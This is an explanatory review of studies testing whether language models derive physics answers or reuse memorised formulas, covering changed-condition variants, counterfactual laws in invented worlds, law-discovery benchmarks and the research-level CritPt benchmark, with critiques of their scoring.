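A model that reuses a formula after the conditions change sometimes checks whether it still applies, correctly finds that it doesn't, and uses it anyway, perhaps because it has no other. The logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide is a fit to detailed calculations of how radiation passes through the atmosphere, so a solver can't derive it from the information in the question. In the quantum variants, a solver needs only the Schrödinger equation and the stated conditions. Reusing a formula in the quantum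 problem is therefore stronger evidence that a model isn't deriving its answer than reusing one in the carbon dioxide problem.

Missing specialist knowledge doesn't explain all the failures, though. In seven of the 72 cases, every openly available model in the comparison failed the outside version at least half the time, even when it had solved the inside one. Several of these cases involve specialised corrections, such as the effect of airflow on an evaporating raindrop, but one involves the roughly exponential rise of water's vapour pressure with temperature, which is standard textbook material.

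Correct answers also need checking, because some are coincidences. Before training some of the smaller models, Ran and colleagues sampled many solutions to the outside versions and reran the few correct programs with new input values. Only about half still gave the correct answer, so each changed-condition variant should be tested with several sets of input values.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on the 46 textbook problems from 34.8% to 54.9%. But the trained models became slightly worse at saying whether the standard formula applied in the cases they had learned to solve. A model can therefore score better on such variants without getting better at judging which formula holds. For Qwen3-8B, the share of remaining wrong answers that matched the standard formula rose from 29.8% to 74.5%. This doesn't prove that the habit of using that formula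 grew stronger, because the training had removed many other errors and left a different set of unsolved cases.

### Simple and hard changes in mathematics

The closest test with a matched control comes from mathematics. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark built from American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two variants of each problem, changing as little text as possible. Both variants have new answers, but the original method still works on the *simple* variant and no longer works on the *hard* one. A second person checked each answer.

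In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the probability is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore sit in consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle. The second presenter is in the middle in a third of the consecutive cases, so the probability is 1/36.

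The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of the 18 models tested. The drop is from the original problems to the hard variants.

| Model | Original | Simple variants | Hard variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 21.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
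| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 15.4 |

Across all 18 models, the mean drop was 2.5 points for the simple variants and 19.9 for the hard ones. The paper's abstract gives different figures for individual models, such as 16.5 for o1-mini, because it measures from the simple variants. None of these models is newer than December 2024, so the scores are out of date, and the study is now more useful for its method.

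Simple variants can detect memorization. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the originals from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from its test set, and it scored 7% on simple variants of the training problems. Most of its successes on the training problems evidently depended on having seen those exact problems. The nine large commercial models show no such pattern. Their mean drop on hard variants was 19 points for problems from the training set and 21 points for the rest, though both sets had been public for years.

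Huang and colleagues looked at hard variants that a model had failed after solving the original or the simple variant, and compared the wrong solutions with the solutions to the easier versions. Some wrong solutions ignored the new condition, and others applied the old technique without checking whether it still worked. From a manual inspection of 20 errors, the researchers attribute 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. The sample is small, so if 8 of 20 errors are of one type, the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 64%.

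Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard variant of the seating problem right in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes came from treating the new condition as the old one. A model may therefore reuse a solution on one attempt and derive the answer on the next, which is why repeated attempts are useful.

Huang and colleagues also counted wrong answers that matched the original problem's answer. These made up 15% of o1-mini's errors on the hard variants and under 10% for most models. That is much lower than the 32 to 69% found for atmospheric formulas, but Ran and colleagues measured something different: they looked for the result of putting the variant's numbers into the old formula. An old method applied to new numbers rarely gives the old answer, so counting repeats of the old answer will miss most reused methods.

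In another experiment, the prompt included the original problem and its solution. This helped on simple variants. On hard variants, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously got wrong and missed 24 it had previously got right. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the example misleading the model, but rerunning the prompt without the example would probably have changed some answers too.

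### Harder variant or reused solution?

A variant that needs a new method may simply be a harder problem. *MATH-Perturb* made its hard variants more difficult on purpose, with instructions that asked for problems requiring deeper understanding and harder techniques. For instance, the writers raised the degree of polynomials or made numbers so large that trying every case was impractical.

The inspected errors allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop came from reuse. o1-mini failed 56 hard variants after solving an easier version. If 40% of those failures were due to reuse, it would account for about 22 problems, or 8 points of the 15.8-point drop. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives about 10 of 25.8 points. The rest would be the ordinary effect of harder mathematics. With samples this small, either estimate could easily be wrong by several points.

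The atmospheric study partly controls for this problem. The given version requires the same calculation as the outside version, and models did about as well on it as on the inside version, so harder calculation can't explain most of the drop. But the replacement formulas are generally less well known than the standard ones, which makes them harder to recall. On the textbook problems, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 with thinking off scored 0.7 points lower on the changed versions than on the originals. They failed more than a fifth of the changed problems, but they failed nearly as many of the originals, so those failures aren't evidence that they were reusing old solutions.

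A direct control would be to write new problems that need the variant's method but don't resemble the original. Suppose a model scores 90% on a set of originals and 70% on their changed-condition variants. If it also scores 70% on new problems as difficult as the variants, difficulty can explain the drop. If it scores 85% on them, about 15 of the 20 points come from the variants' resemblance to the originals.

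This comparison works only if the fresh problems are as difficult as the variants. Physics students who haven't studied the original problems could test this by attempting both sets. If they do equally well on both, the sets are a fair match. Students who know the original solutions are less suitable, because they may reuse them on the variants and make the variants look harder than they are. Huang and colleagues report no human scores of this kind.

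Researchers can also change a problem in ways that make it easier. For example, once a solver understands the boundary condition on a ring, the lowest energy of a particle there takes less work to find than that of a particle between two walls. If a model solves the two-wall problem and then gives the same energy for the ring, greater difficulty is a poor explanation for the error.

### Removing premises from a derivation

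Researchers can also remove an assumption without replacing it. In *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*, Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) did this with derivations in electromagnetism and in quantum, classical and statistical mechanics. They expanded material from Wikipedia into 218 short derivations with roughly one operation per step. A model received the premises (the starting equations) and the final equation, and had to write the steps between them.

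About half of the derivations had at least three premises, and the researchers then removed the last one or two from each of these. The model had to recall what was missing or derive the result another way. The researchers scored its answers with several measures of textual overlap with a reference derivation. One of these was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. GPT-4's BLEU score fell from 79.7 to 73.8 with one premise removed and to 58.9 with two. GPT-3.5's fell from 68.7 to 65.6 and 44.4.

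Overlap is a poor measure of correctness. A correct derivation by another route can share little text with the reference, and one incorrect derivation by GPT-4 scored 71. Meadows and colleagues therefore checked 300 derivations by hand and found the same pattern, with the second removal hurting performance more than the first.

They also found that the models often worked backwards from the final equation. In one example, the starting equation defined the spread of a particle's momentum, σₚ², as the integral of p²|φ(p)|², where p is the momentum and φ is the particle's wavefunction. GPT-4 had to write this as ⟨g|g⟩, the product of a quantum state with itself. The natural step is to let g stand for pφ(p), but GPT-4 set ⟨g| equal to the whole integral and |g⟩ equal to 1. The product is right, but ⟨g| and |g⟩ should describe the same state, and they can't if one is the integral and the other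 is 1.

Meadows and colleagues conclude that the models mostly ignored the physical context. That seems fair for derivations with all their premises, but when premises are missing, working backwards from the result may be the only option. The paper illustrates the method with a prompt that defines q(a) = eᵃ and asks for a derivation of e^G(a) = 1, but the premise defining G has been removed. A model can only assume that G is zero or point out that something is missing, which is not the derivation the task asked for. This example has too few premises to have been in the experiment. The argument that a model with real understanding should make no errors after a premise is removed holds only when that premise is a known law and not an arbitrary definition.

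### Problems that lack information

If a problem omits information that nobody could infer, the correct response is to say so. *QuestBench* (2025) treats a question as a set of variables, the constraints that connect them and a target, and calls the question underspecified if the constraints and known values don't determine the target. For example, someone who had x eggs and ate one has x − 1 left, but the number can't be calculated until x is known, so a good model should ask for x.

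Missing information can be hard to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), which uses medical examples, contrasts it with ambiguity, where the competing readings are present in the text. Nothing in the text points to a missing value, and a model can assume one without saying so and answer confidently. Lu and colleagues describe similar behaviour in physics, where models faced with a choice between solution paths tend to pick one without justifying it or asking for clarification.

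In a particle-in-a-box problem, a missing length is easier to spot than missing boundary conditions. If a question asks for an electron's lowest energy in joules without giving the length of the box, the solver can't calculate it. If the question gives the length but not the conditions at the ends, the formula for two hard walls still produces a number, but the correct answer could be that number, a quarter of it or zero, depending on the conditions. Most physicists would assume hard walls, though, and a fair grader would accept the usual answer from a model that stated this assumption.

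Real problems often leave out information that a competent solver can fill in. *Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 40 homework problems from an engineering physics course. Some supplied all the data, while others required the solver to work out what data were needed and how to get them. *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment and counts 24 of the 40 problems as lacking numerical values. By default, ChatGPT didn't check whether its solution met the problem's original goal. The researchers suggested instructing it to say whether its solution was plausible and why.

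Estimation problems require a model to supply missing values, such as the mass of a car, but doing so is a failure when the problem is meant to be unsolvable. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of problem without telling the model whether to estimate missing values will penalise sensible behaviour in one of them.

Results for recent models on deliberately incomplete physics problems are hard to find. A useful test would pair each incomplete problem with a complete version and report how often the model flags each kind as incomplete. Without the complete versions, a model that flagged every problem would score perfectly, even though it couldn't distinguish between the two kinds.

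## Changed laws of physics

When only a boundary condition changes, another textbook may still contain the new solution, but this is much less likely when a law changes. Few textbooks, if any, work out the frequencies of a string whose wave speed is proportional to the wavelength, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised the answer. If the problem makes the new law clear and the model still gives the real-world answer, it has followed its *prior*, the assumptions it learned in training, instead of the new law.

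That conclusion holds only if the problem contains enough information to reveal the new law, because otherwise it is sensible to assume real physics. The wrong answer must also match the one that the familiar solution gives, as it must for problems with changed conditions.

### Applying a changed law and inferring one

Researchers can state a counterfactual law, as in the string problem, so that the model only has to apply it. They can also make the problem harder by supplying measurements and leaving the model to infer the law. The measurements might include a speed of 240 m/s at a wavelength of 1.20 m and 120 m/s at 0.60 m, but the model would need more than these two, because many formulas fit both.

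Recent studies of altered physics mostly test whether a model can infer a law. A model that can't may still apply the law correctly when given it, so a low score in these studies is not evidence that a model would ignore a false law written into the question.

### Three invented worlds

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026; not the lead author of ABench-Physics) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three sets of physical laws. In the first world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces F = ma. A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops when the push ends. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster and every substance moves towards its natural place. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity loses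 1% of its value each second.

The prompts never mention these laws. Instead, the model gets 10 or 12 observations in everyday language, for example that a block glides at twice the pace when pulled with twice the effort. It then works through four stages:

- In the *induction* stage, it proposes rules that explain all the observations.
- In the *formulation* stage, it rewrites the rules so that someone else could use them, and says where they apply.
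- In the *prediction* stage, it uses the rewritten rules to predict what happens in five new situations.
- In the *review* stage, it looks for errors in its first three answers.

Each stage runs in a new session that receives only the model's earlier answers, without the reasoning behind them. A full pass requires success in the first three stages, including all five predictions. In the first two worlds, the rules must also be well organised, with links between them and no repetition. The review is scored separately. Each model had five trials in each world.

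| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force proportional to velocity | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

In the first world, the models passed six of 15 trials, but all 45 of their numerical predictions, three per trial, followed the new law. For one prediction, they had to work out how much longer a stone takes to fall from a tower twice as tall. Under F = mv the stone falls at a constant speed, so it takes twice as long, whereas a real stone would take √2 (about 1.41) times as long. GPT-5.5 got the physics right at every stage of all five of its trials, but failed three because the rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Without the requirement for organisation, the models would have passed nine of the 15 trials.

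Zhang says that Gemini failed the induction stage four times because it brought F = ma back in. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the predictions, which the model made from its own rules. Three of the four trials passed all five predictions, and the fourth got the numerical ones right, whereas rules based on F = ma would have given an incorrect value of 1.41 for the stone. Some of the failures may therefore have come from an omitted condition or from the wording.

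The first world's law, F = mv, is also partly familiar. An object pulled slowly through thick syrup moves at a speed proportional to the force on it, and physics teachers know F = mv as a common misconception. The models may have recognised the pattern, so their success is weaker evidence that they derived their answers than success with a law nobody has written about would be.

### A 1% loss applied to the wrong quantity

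In Decay World, the model can work out the rate from the numbers in any of three observations. One describes a weight on a spring that swings 10 cm to either side at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. The swing is therefore multiplied by (3.7/10)^(1/100), or 0.99, each second. Hot water cooling from 353 to 319 K in 10 seconds gives the same factor, as does a top slowing from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds.

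Each trial then asked for four numerical predictions. One question concerns a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second. After 100 seconds its speed should be

200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 73 radians per second.

Suppose a model assumes that the wheel's energy, rather than its speed, loses 1% each second. In real physics, the energy of a spinning wheel is proportional to the square of its speed, so the speed falls only by the square root of the energy's factor:

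200 × √(0.99¹⁰⁰) = 121 radians per second.

The direction is right, but the wheel slows too little. The same mistake gives 8.6° instead of 7.4° for a pendulum released at 10° and left for 30 seconds. But the question about a cup of tea that cools from 400 K for a minute can't reveal this error, because thermal energy is proportional to absolute temperature in the simple textbook treatment, so both methods give 219 K.

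All 60 numerical predictions in Decay World had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong ratio. Zhang reports that the wrong ratios most often came from treating energy as the decaying quantity, and concludes that the models can get the qualitative physics right while getting the quantitative physics wrong. The paper doesn't list the wrong values, but the raw responses are public.

The models got the direction right all 60 times, but a model that had learned only that everything shrinks would have too, because all four quantities get smaller. The results do show that the models didn't simply use real physics, in which the insulated tea would stay hot and the frictionless wheel would keep spinning at the same speed.

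The 23 errors may not all show real physics overriding the evidence, because the law of Decay World contradicts itself. The height that a pendulum bob reaches is roughly proportional to the square of its angle. If the angle loses 1% per second, the height loses about 2%, but the law requires both to lose 1% because both are measurable.

The fourth numerical question, about a marble in orbit, has a similar problem. The correct answer is that the orbit's radius shrinks from 1.0 m to 0.55 m in a minute. Gravity still works normally in this world, so a marble on the smaller circular orbit should move about 35% faster. But the marble's speed is also measurable, so it should have fallen by 45%. A solver has to guess which quantity the 1% applies to. For the flywheel, the solver can tell from the numbers given for the spinning top, but no observation gives figures for an orbit.

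Some errors also began before the prediction stage. Zhang separated the stages partly to stop mistakes from carrying over, but each stage still starts from the model's previous answer. In 11 of the 15 Decay World trials, the model made predictions from rules that had already failed the formulation stage. In each of the other four, the rules had passed, but the model still got at least one prediction wrong. Those four trials are the best evidence that the models had trouble applying the law. Giving every model the same correct rules before the prediction stage would test this directly.

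The total of 0 out of 15 also reflects the all-or-nothing scoring. If a model has a 62% chance of getting each numerical prediction right, it will get all four right only 15% of the time, or in about two trials out of 15. One Gemini trial did pass the prediction stage, but it had failed both earlier stages.

### Banned words and disputed marks

At the induction stage, a model fails if it uses any word from a list of modern physics terms. The longest list, for Decay World, has more than 20 terms, including "force" and "resistance". The list for F = mv includes "acceleration", "friction" and "mass", so a model fails even if it correctly says there is no friction, although the prompt warns about this. The ban is meant to stop models from relying on familiar vocabulary, but it also means the score partly measures how well they follow instructions.

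Aristotle's world has a deeper problem, because its 12 observations are all true in the real world too. An iron ball dropped through air from a tall tower lands before a dried pea, smoke rises, and a cart stops some time after the pushing ends. Newton's laws explain all of this, so a model that uses them is consistent with the evidence even though it fails to produce the theory that the marking requires. One of Claude's trials lost marks for describing some bodies as "denser", although density explains well why a stone sinks and oak floats.

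Another Claude trial passed the first two stages but then predicted that a feather would fall straight down in an airless chamber. According to the answer key, no such chamber can exist, because Aristotle rejected the idea of a vacuum. None of the 12 observations mentions a vacuum, so the key rewards remembering Aristotle, which is the opposite of the test's purpose. Some other failures were real errors. In two trials, Gemini predicted that an arrow would drop straight down on leaving the bow, although one observation describes an arrow flying forward for many paces.

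A Claude model and a GPT model marked every answer. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers in a round, a person reviewed the disputed ones. Every world needed this review, and neither judge was reliably better. In the first reviewed round of each world, the person sided with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 disputes about the F = mv world, 3 of 17 about Aristotle's world and 12 of 18 about Decay World. In 16 of the 18 Decay World disputes, the GPT judge had objected to a word that either wasn't in the answer or wasn't banned.

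The human review corrected such mistakes only when the other judge disagreed, so any errors that the judges shared remain in the results. Zhang is the study's only author, so the person who designed the worlds presumably also settled the disputes. But Zhang fixed the marking rules before collecting the data and published the prompts, responses and verdicts, so others can mark the trials again.

The samples are also small. If the trials were independent, 6 passes out of 15 would be compatible with a true pass rate between about 20% and 64%. Zhang acknowledges that five trials per model are too few to rank the models. The results for the first two worlds also come from a second version of the test, which added a paragraph asking for the smallest possible set of rules. Both pass rates were lower without that paragraph.

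### Models reviewing their own answers

In the review stage, the models usually missed the errors that the judges had found. Thirty trials had failed at least one of the first three stages on content, and in 22 of them the model reported no earlier error. That happened in 5 of the 6 failed trials with F = mv, 7 of 9 with Aristotle's mechanics and 10 of 15 in Decay World. Gemini reported no earlier error in 12 of its 14 failed trials, Claude in 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 in 4 of 6.

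Zhang takes this as a sign that self-review is weak however difficult the world is. The result is plausible, but the test puts the models at a disadvantage. During review, the model sees its three earlier answers but not the original observations, so it can check whether its predictions follow from its rules but not whether the rules fit the evidence. Some of the "errors" also concern wording or Aristotle's views on vacuums, so a model could reasonably decide that its physics was sound.

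The published rates also exclude the trials with no error in the first three stages, including nine in the first world. If a model reported mistakes in those trials too, its correct reports elsewhere would be little evidence that it can detect errors.

### Real and altered laws side by side

Zhang's study has no matching test with real laws, so it can't show how much harder the altered ones are. The benchmark in *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) has real and altered versions of 20 historical laws, nearly all from physics, and of 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026. Both versions have the same inputs, outputs and limits on experiments, so their scores can be compared.

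One historical law is Coulomb's law, which says that the electric force between two charges is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In the real version of the task, two charges of 5 nC exert a force of 22.5 μN on each other at 10 cm, and so 5.6 μN at 20 cm. One alteration makes the force inversely proportional to the distance instead of its square. With that change alone, the force at 20 cm would be 11.2 μN. Other alterations make a pendulum's period depend on the mass of its bob, or add an interaction between two inputs.

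The researchers tested each model with no measurements, with four measurements they chose, and with measurements from experiments the model designed. The model then submitted a formula, and an attempt succeeded if the formula's predictions for new inputs were all within a set tolerance. In an easier version, the model also received the real and altered formulas and had to work out which one applied.

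The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on the historical laws. Each figure is based on 60 attempts, three for each law.

| Model | No data: real law | Four measurements: real | Four measurements: altered | Own experiments: real | Own experiments: altered | Both formulas and four measurements: real | Both formulas and four measurements: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.7 | 100 | 20.0 | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 100 |
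| GPT-5.5 | 60.0 | 100 | 18.3 | 98.3 | 85.0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3 | 100 | 18.3 | 100 | 63.3 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.0 | 100 | 15.0 | 75.0 | 35.0 | 100 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.7 | 91.7 | 15.0 | 75.0 | 28.3 | 95.0 | 45.0 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 41.7 | 73.3 | 10.0 | 56.7 | 8.3 | 83.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 51.7 | 86.7 | 16.7 | 48.3 | 6.7 | 96.7 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 51.7 | 78.3 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 | 40.0 |
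| Qwen3.6 Plus | 20.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 1.7 |

When given no measurements and no formulas to choose from, every model scored zero on the altered laws. Nothing in the task reveals how the laws were changed, so these zeros do not indicate a failure of reasoning. The scores of 20 to 60% on the real laws are more informative because they show how often a model could succeed from prior knowledge alone.

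The large drops with four measurements don't show that the models ignored evidence either, because even a perfect reasoner would do worse on the altered laws. In Faraday's law of induction, for example, the voltage depends on the number of turns in the coil, its area, the change in magnetic field and the time the change takes. If each of these four inputs had an unknown power and the formula an unknown constant, there would be five unknowns and only four measurements. A solver who knows the real law already has the powers and needs only the constant.

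When the models could run their own experiments, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, succeeded in 95% of attempts on the altered laws and 100% on the real ones. It could not have scored 95% by using the real formulas, because the researchers checked that each one fails the prediction test in the altered version. So with enough data, the model almost always overcame its expectation that the real laws would hold, at least in simulations without measurement noise.

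The clearest evidence that models favor familiar laws over the data comes from weaker models that were given both formulas. They didn't have to come up with the altered formula, and a single measurement can usually show which one applies. Yet GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95% on real laws to 45% on altered ones, and Qwen3.7 Plus fell from 87% to 40%. Part of the drop may come from mistakes in copying or calculating with the altered formulas, which can be more complicated. The three strongest models scored 100% on both real and altered laws. The version with both formulas is also the closest SciGame comes to testing whether a model can apply a law it has been given.

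Zhao and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from a stricter measure, which also requires the submitted formula to match the hidden one exactly. With four measurements, every model scored zero on this measure for the altered historical laws. The nine scores on the real laws average 52% in the paper's table, though its text gives 58.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the real laws may keep models from accepting the altered ones.

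But a model can miss the exact formula without falling back on the familiar one. When Astra ran its own experiments, it matched the altered historical formula exactly in only one of 60 attempts, even though its predictions passed in 57. According to the researchers, powerful models tend to fit the data with polynomials, which can predict well without having the right form. Exact matches were also uncommon on real laws from recent papers. Astra's predictions passed every time, but its formula matched exactly in only 19% of attempts, compared with 17% on altered versions of those laws.

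The recent laws also help show whether models do worse on altered laws because they know the originals or because the altered laws are harder. The researchers took the recent laws from papers published after the models' reported training cutoffs, so the models are much less likely to have memorised them. When it ran its own experiments, GPT-5.5 scored 17 points lower on altered versions of the recent laws than on the real ones, and 13 points lower for the historical laws. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain its drop. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped by 17 points on recent laws and 37 on historical ones, which fits the idea that models find famous laws harder to set aside. The comparison is only approximate because the researchers altered the two collections in different ways.

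Even when a model finds an altered law, it usually needs more experiments than it does for the real one. For the recent laws, successful attempts on the real versions most commonly took three to six experiments, and most took no more than 16. Successful attempts on the altered versions were concentrated between 9 and 64 experiments.

### Failing to give up a hypothesis

In NewtonBench, an earlier benchmark, models also have to infer altered laws by experiment. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. In a gravity task, for instance, the model chooses two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the force. The law may be an equation on its own or part of a larger system, where the model has to separate it from other effects.

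*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest published scores, from November 2026, for three lighter models using a simple method that alternates between reasoning and experiments. Gemini-3.7-Flash found the right formula in 37.7% of tasks, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 46.6% and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 66.5%. Muse-Glimmer's accuracy ranged from 94.4% for the easiest bare equations to 12.5% for the hardest equations in complex systems. The laws are altered at every level, so an altered law alone doesn't stop this model from finding the answer.

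Yu and colleagues also classified the errors in 243 of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's attempts. In 15.7% of them, the model recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. In 25.1%, it made claims that its own data didn't support. In another 16.9%, it considered too few possibilities, which could also happen if it searched mainly among familiar laws. The categories don't record whether the hypothesis it kept was the real-world law, so it's unclear how often a familiar law caused the error.

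The researchers then gave the model a running record of its hypotheses and the observations that supported or contradicted each one. They also had the model compare four new hypotheses at a time and check its conclusion before submitting it. Failures to revise a hypothesis fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, and accuracy rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. When the researchers removed the step that updated the model's confidence in each hypothesis, accuracy was still 57.7%, so much of the gain seems to have come from the other changes.

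*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder to recognise what has changed. Its 22 simulated worlds include forces that vary over time, invisible particles and extra dimensions. The model is told that the laws may differ from real ones, and it investigates by releasing test particles and measuring their paths. To pass, it must predict new paths accurately and explain the physics well enough to score highly when a language model marks the explanation against a rubric written by experts.

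Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of worlds on a single attempt and GPT-5.5 passed 22%. With five attempts at each world, they passed 50% and 36% at least once. GPT-5.5 predicted the paths more accurately than Opus 4.7. Its predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after about four. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a candidate law early and adjust its parameters instead of reconsidering the idea behind it. That would be a form of crowding out, but the early candidate need not be a familiar law, and the benchmark has no matching worlds with real physics for comparison.

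They attribute the failures on the hardest worlds mainly to too little experimentation. In one example, the force changed over time, but the model took measurements at too few moments to detect the change. It had no evidence against a constant force, so its mistake was in its choice of experiments.

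## Research-level problems and checks without an answer key

A variant is useful only if somebody knows its correct answer. Working out that answer takes a few minutes for a problem about a vibrating string or a braking car, but it can take a physicist days for a problem from current research. Research-level benchmarks therefore mostly rely on new problems instead of variants.

### Why research-level variants are scarce

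Changing the numbers in a problem is easy but barely tests a symbolic derivation. Once a model has the formula π²ħ²/(2mL²) for a particle between two hard walls, changing the mass or the width only tests whether it can substitute values. Many research problems ask for a formula and contain few numbers to change.

A new condition is a better test, but it can make the expert's solution useless. Each challenge in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* took more than 40 hours of expert work on average, and most went through at least three rounds of revision. Even if each changed-condition variant took only 20 hours, writing three for each of the 71 challenges would take 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

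Low scores are another obstacle, because a drop can't be larger than the original score. When CritPt came out in 2025, the best model without tools scored 5.7%, equivalent to 4 of the 70 test problems. Even if that model had failed every variant, its score would have dropped by only 5.7 points.

Some research results also stay the same when the problem changes. In condensed matter physics, materials with different microscopic details can share a topological number, a whole number that describes the overall structure of their quantum states, so an answer remembered for one material would still be correct for another. The CritPt team avoided such quantities, and common values like 0, 1/2 and π, by asking for at least one result that depends on the details of the system.

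### Unpublished problems

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) was an early attempt to extend testing beyond textbook physics, with problems ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level. In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026), Hell and Thiele summarised the results from TPBench and similar benchmarks, writing that frontier models without dedicated tools could not solve most of the research-level problems.

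CritPt's designers credit TPBench as an influence on their answer formats. More than 50 physicists wrote the CritPt challenges, drawing on their own research. Some modify a published result, some apply a known method to a new system, and others ask for an intermediate step that a paper left out. The challenges should be solvable with public knowledge, but their answers should be impossible to find by searching the web.

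A model first writes its solution freely and then copies the final answer into a code template. A program compares numbers with the answer key using a tolerance set by the expert, and uses algebra software to test whether formulas are equivalent. If a formula has too many equivalent forms, the model has to submit a Python function, which the grader runs on selected inputs. This avoids using a second language model as judge, though the answer key can still be wrong.

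The team published the solution to one challenge and kept the other 70 secret. Outside testers send their models' answers to a grading server, which accepts only complete sets of 70, returns only the overall score, and limits each account to ten submissions a day. These rules make it harder to work out the answers by trial and error, but also harder for outsiders to notice a faulty answer key, because the server doesn't show which answers it rejected.

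### Repeated attempts and later scores

The CritPt team ran each model five times on the 70 secret challenges. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, averaged 5.7% without tools, 10.6% with a code interpreter, and 12.6% with both a code interpreter and web search. The team also measured the share of challenges a model solved in at least four of the five runs, which for GPT-5 was 4.3%, 8.6% and 10.0% in the same three setups.

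The team takes the lower scores as a sign that the models' behaviour is highly random. More encouragingly, most of GPT-5's successes without tools came from problems it could solve fairly reliably. It succeeded in 20 of 350 attempts, and 12 to 15 of those successes must have come from the three challenges it solved consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro had seven successes and solved no challenge more than three times.

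CritPt has no matched variants, but two questions in its published example are close to a matched pair. Both are about the same error-prone circuit, which links four qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) into two pairs. The first question is how well the final state matches the intended one. The second is how well the encoded information survives after the experimenter discards every run with a detectable error. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini both solved the first question in all five attempts, but o3 solved the second in two and o4-mini in one. GPT-5 solved both every time. The second question is harder, so the lower scores may reflect that difficulty rather than models reusing their first solution.

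Scores on the secret challenges have since risen considerably. On 28 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 35.7% without tools. The benchmark's designers have also released a revised dataset, CritPt v2. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs each of v2's 70 problems five times and includes the 40 hardest in its overall index. Models can run code on v2, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those on the original.

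The original scores may also understate what the models can do. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes what appears to be the audit by Ansari and colleagues. Physicists examined 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on six benchmarks and found only 12 genuine physics errors. On CritPt, one leading model's score rose from about 32% to 94.4% on the 54 challenges the physicists kept.

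That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the second figure is a pass@4 score, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would score about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). The physicists had also removed some problems, leaving 54 of the original 70. But the model solved 51 of those 54 at least once, so even if it had failed all the removed problems, its pass@4 score on the full set would have been 73%. At least some of the low scores on this benchmark therefore seem to have come from the benchmark itself.

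### What new problems and variants each test

On a truly new problem, a model has to find a method without a solved version to copy, which is closer to what a physicist would want from it. But if it fails, it may have lacked specialist knowledge, made a slip in a long calculation or used a familiar method where it doesn't apply.

Comparing a model's results on a variant and its original helps narrow down why the model fails, but a set of variants tests less than research-level problems do. A model could solve every variant of the particle-in-a-box problem and still be unable to choose a method for an unfamiliar material.

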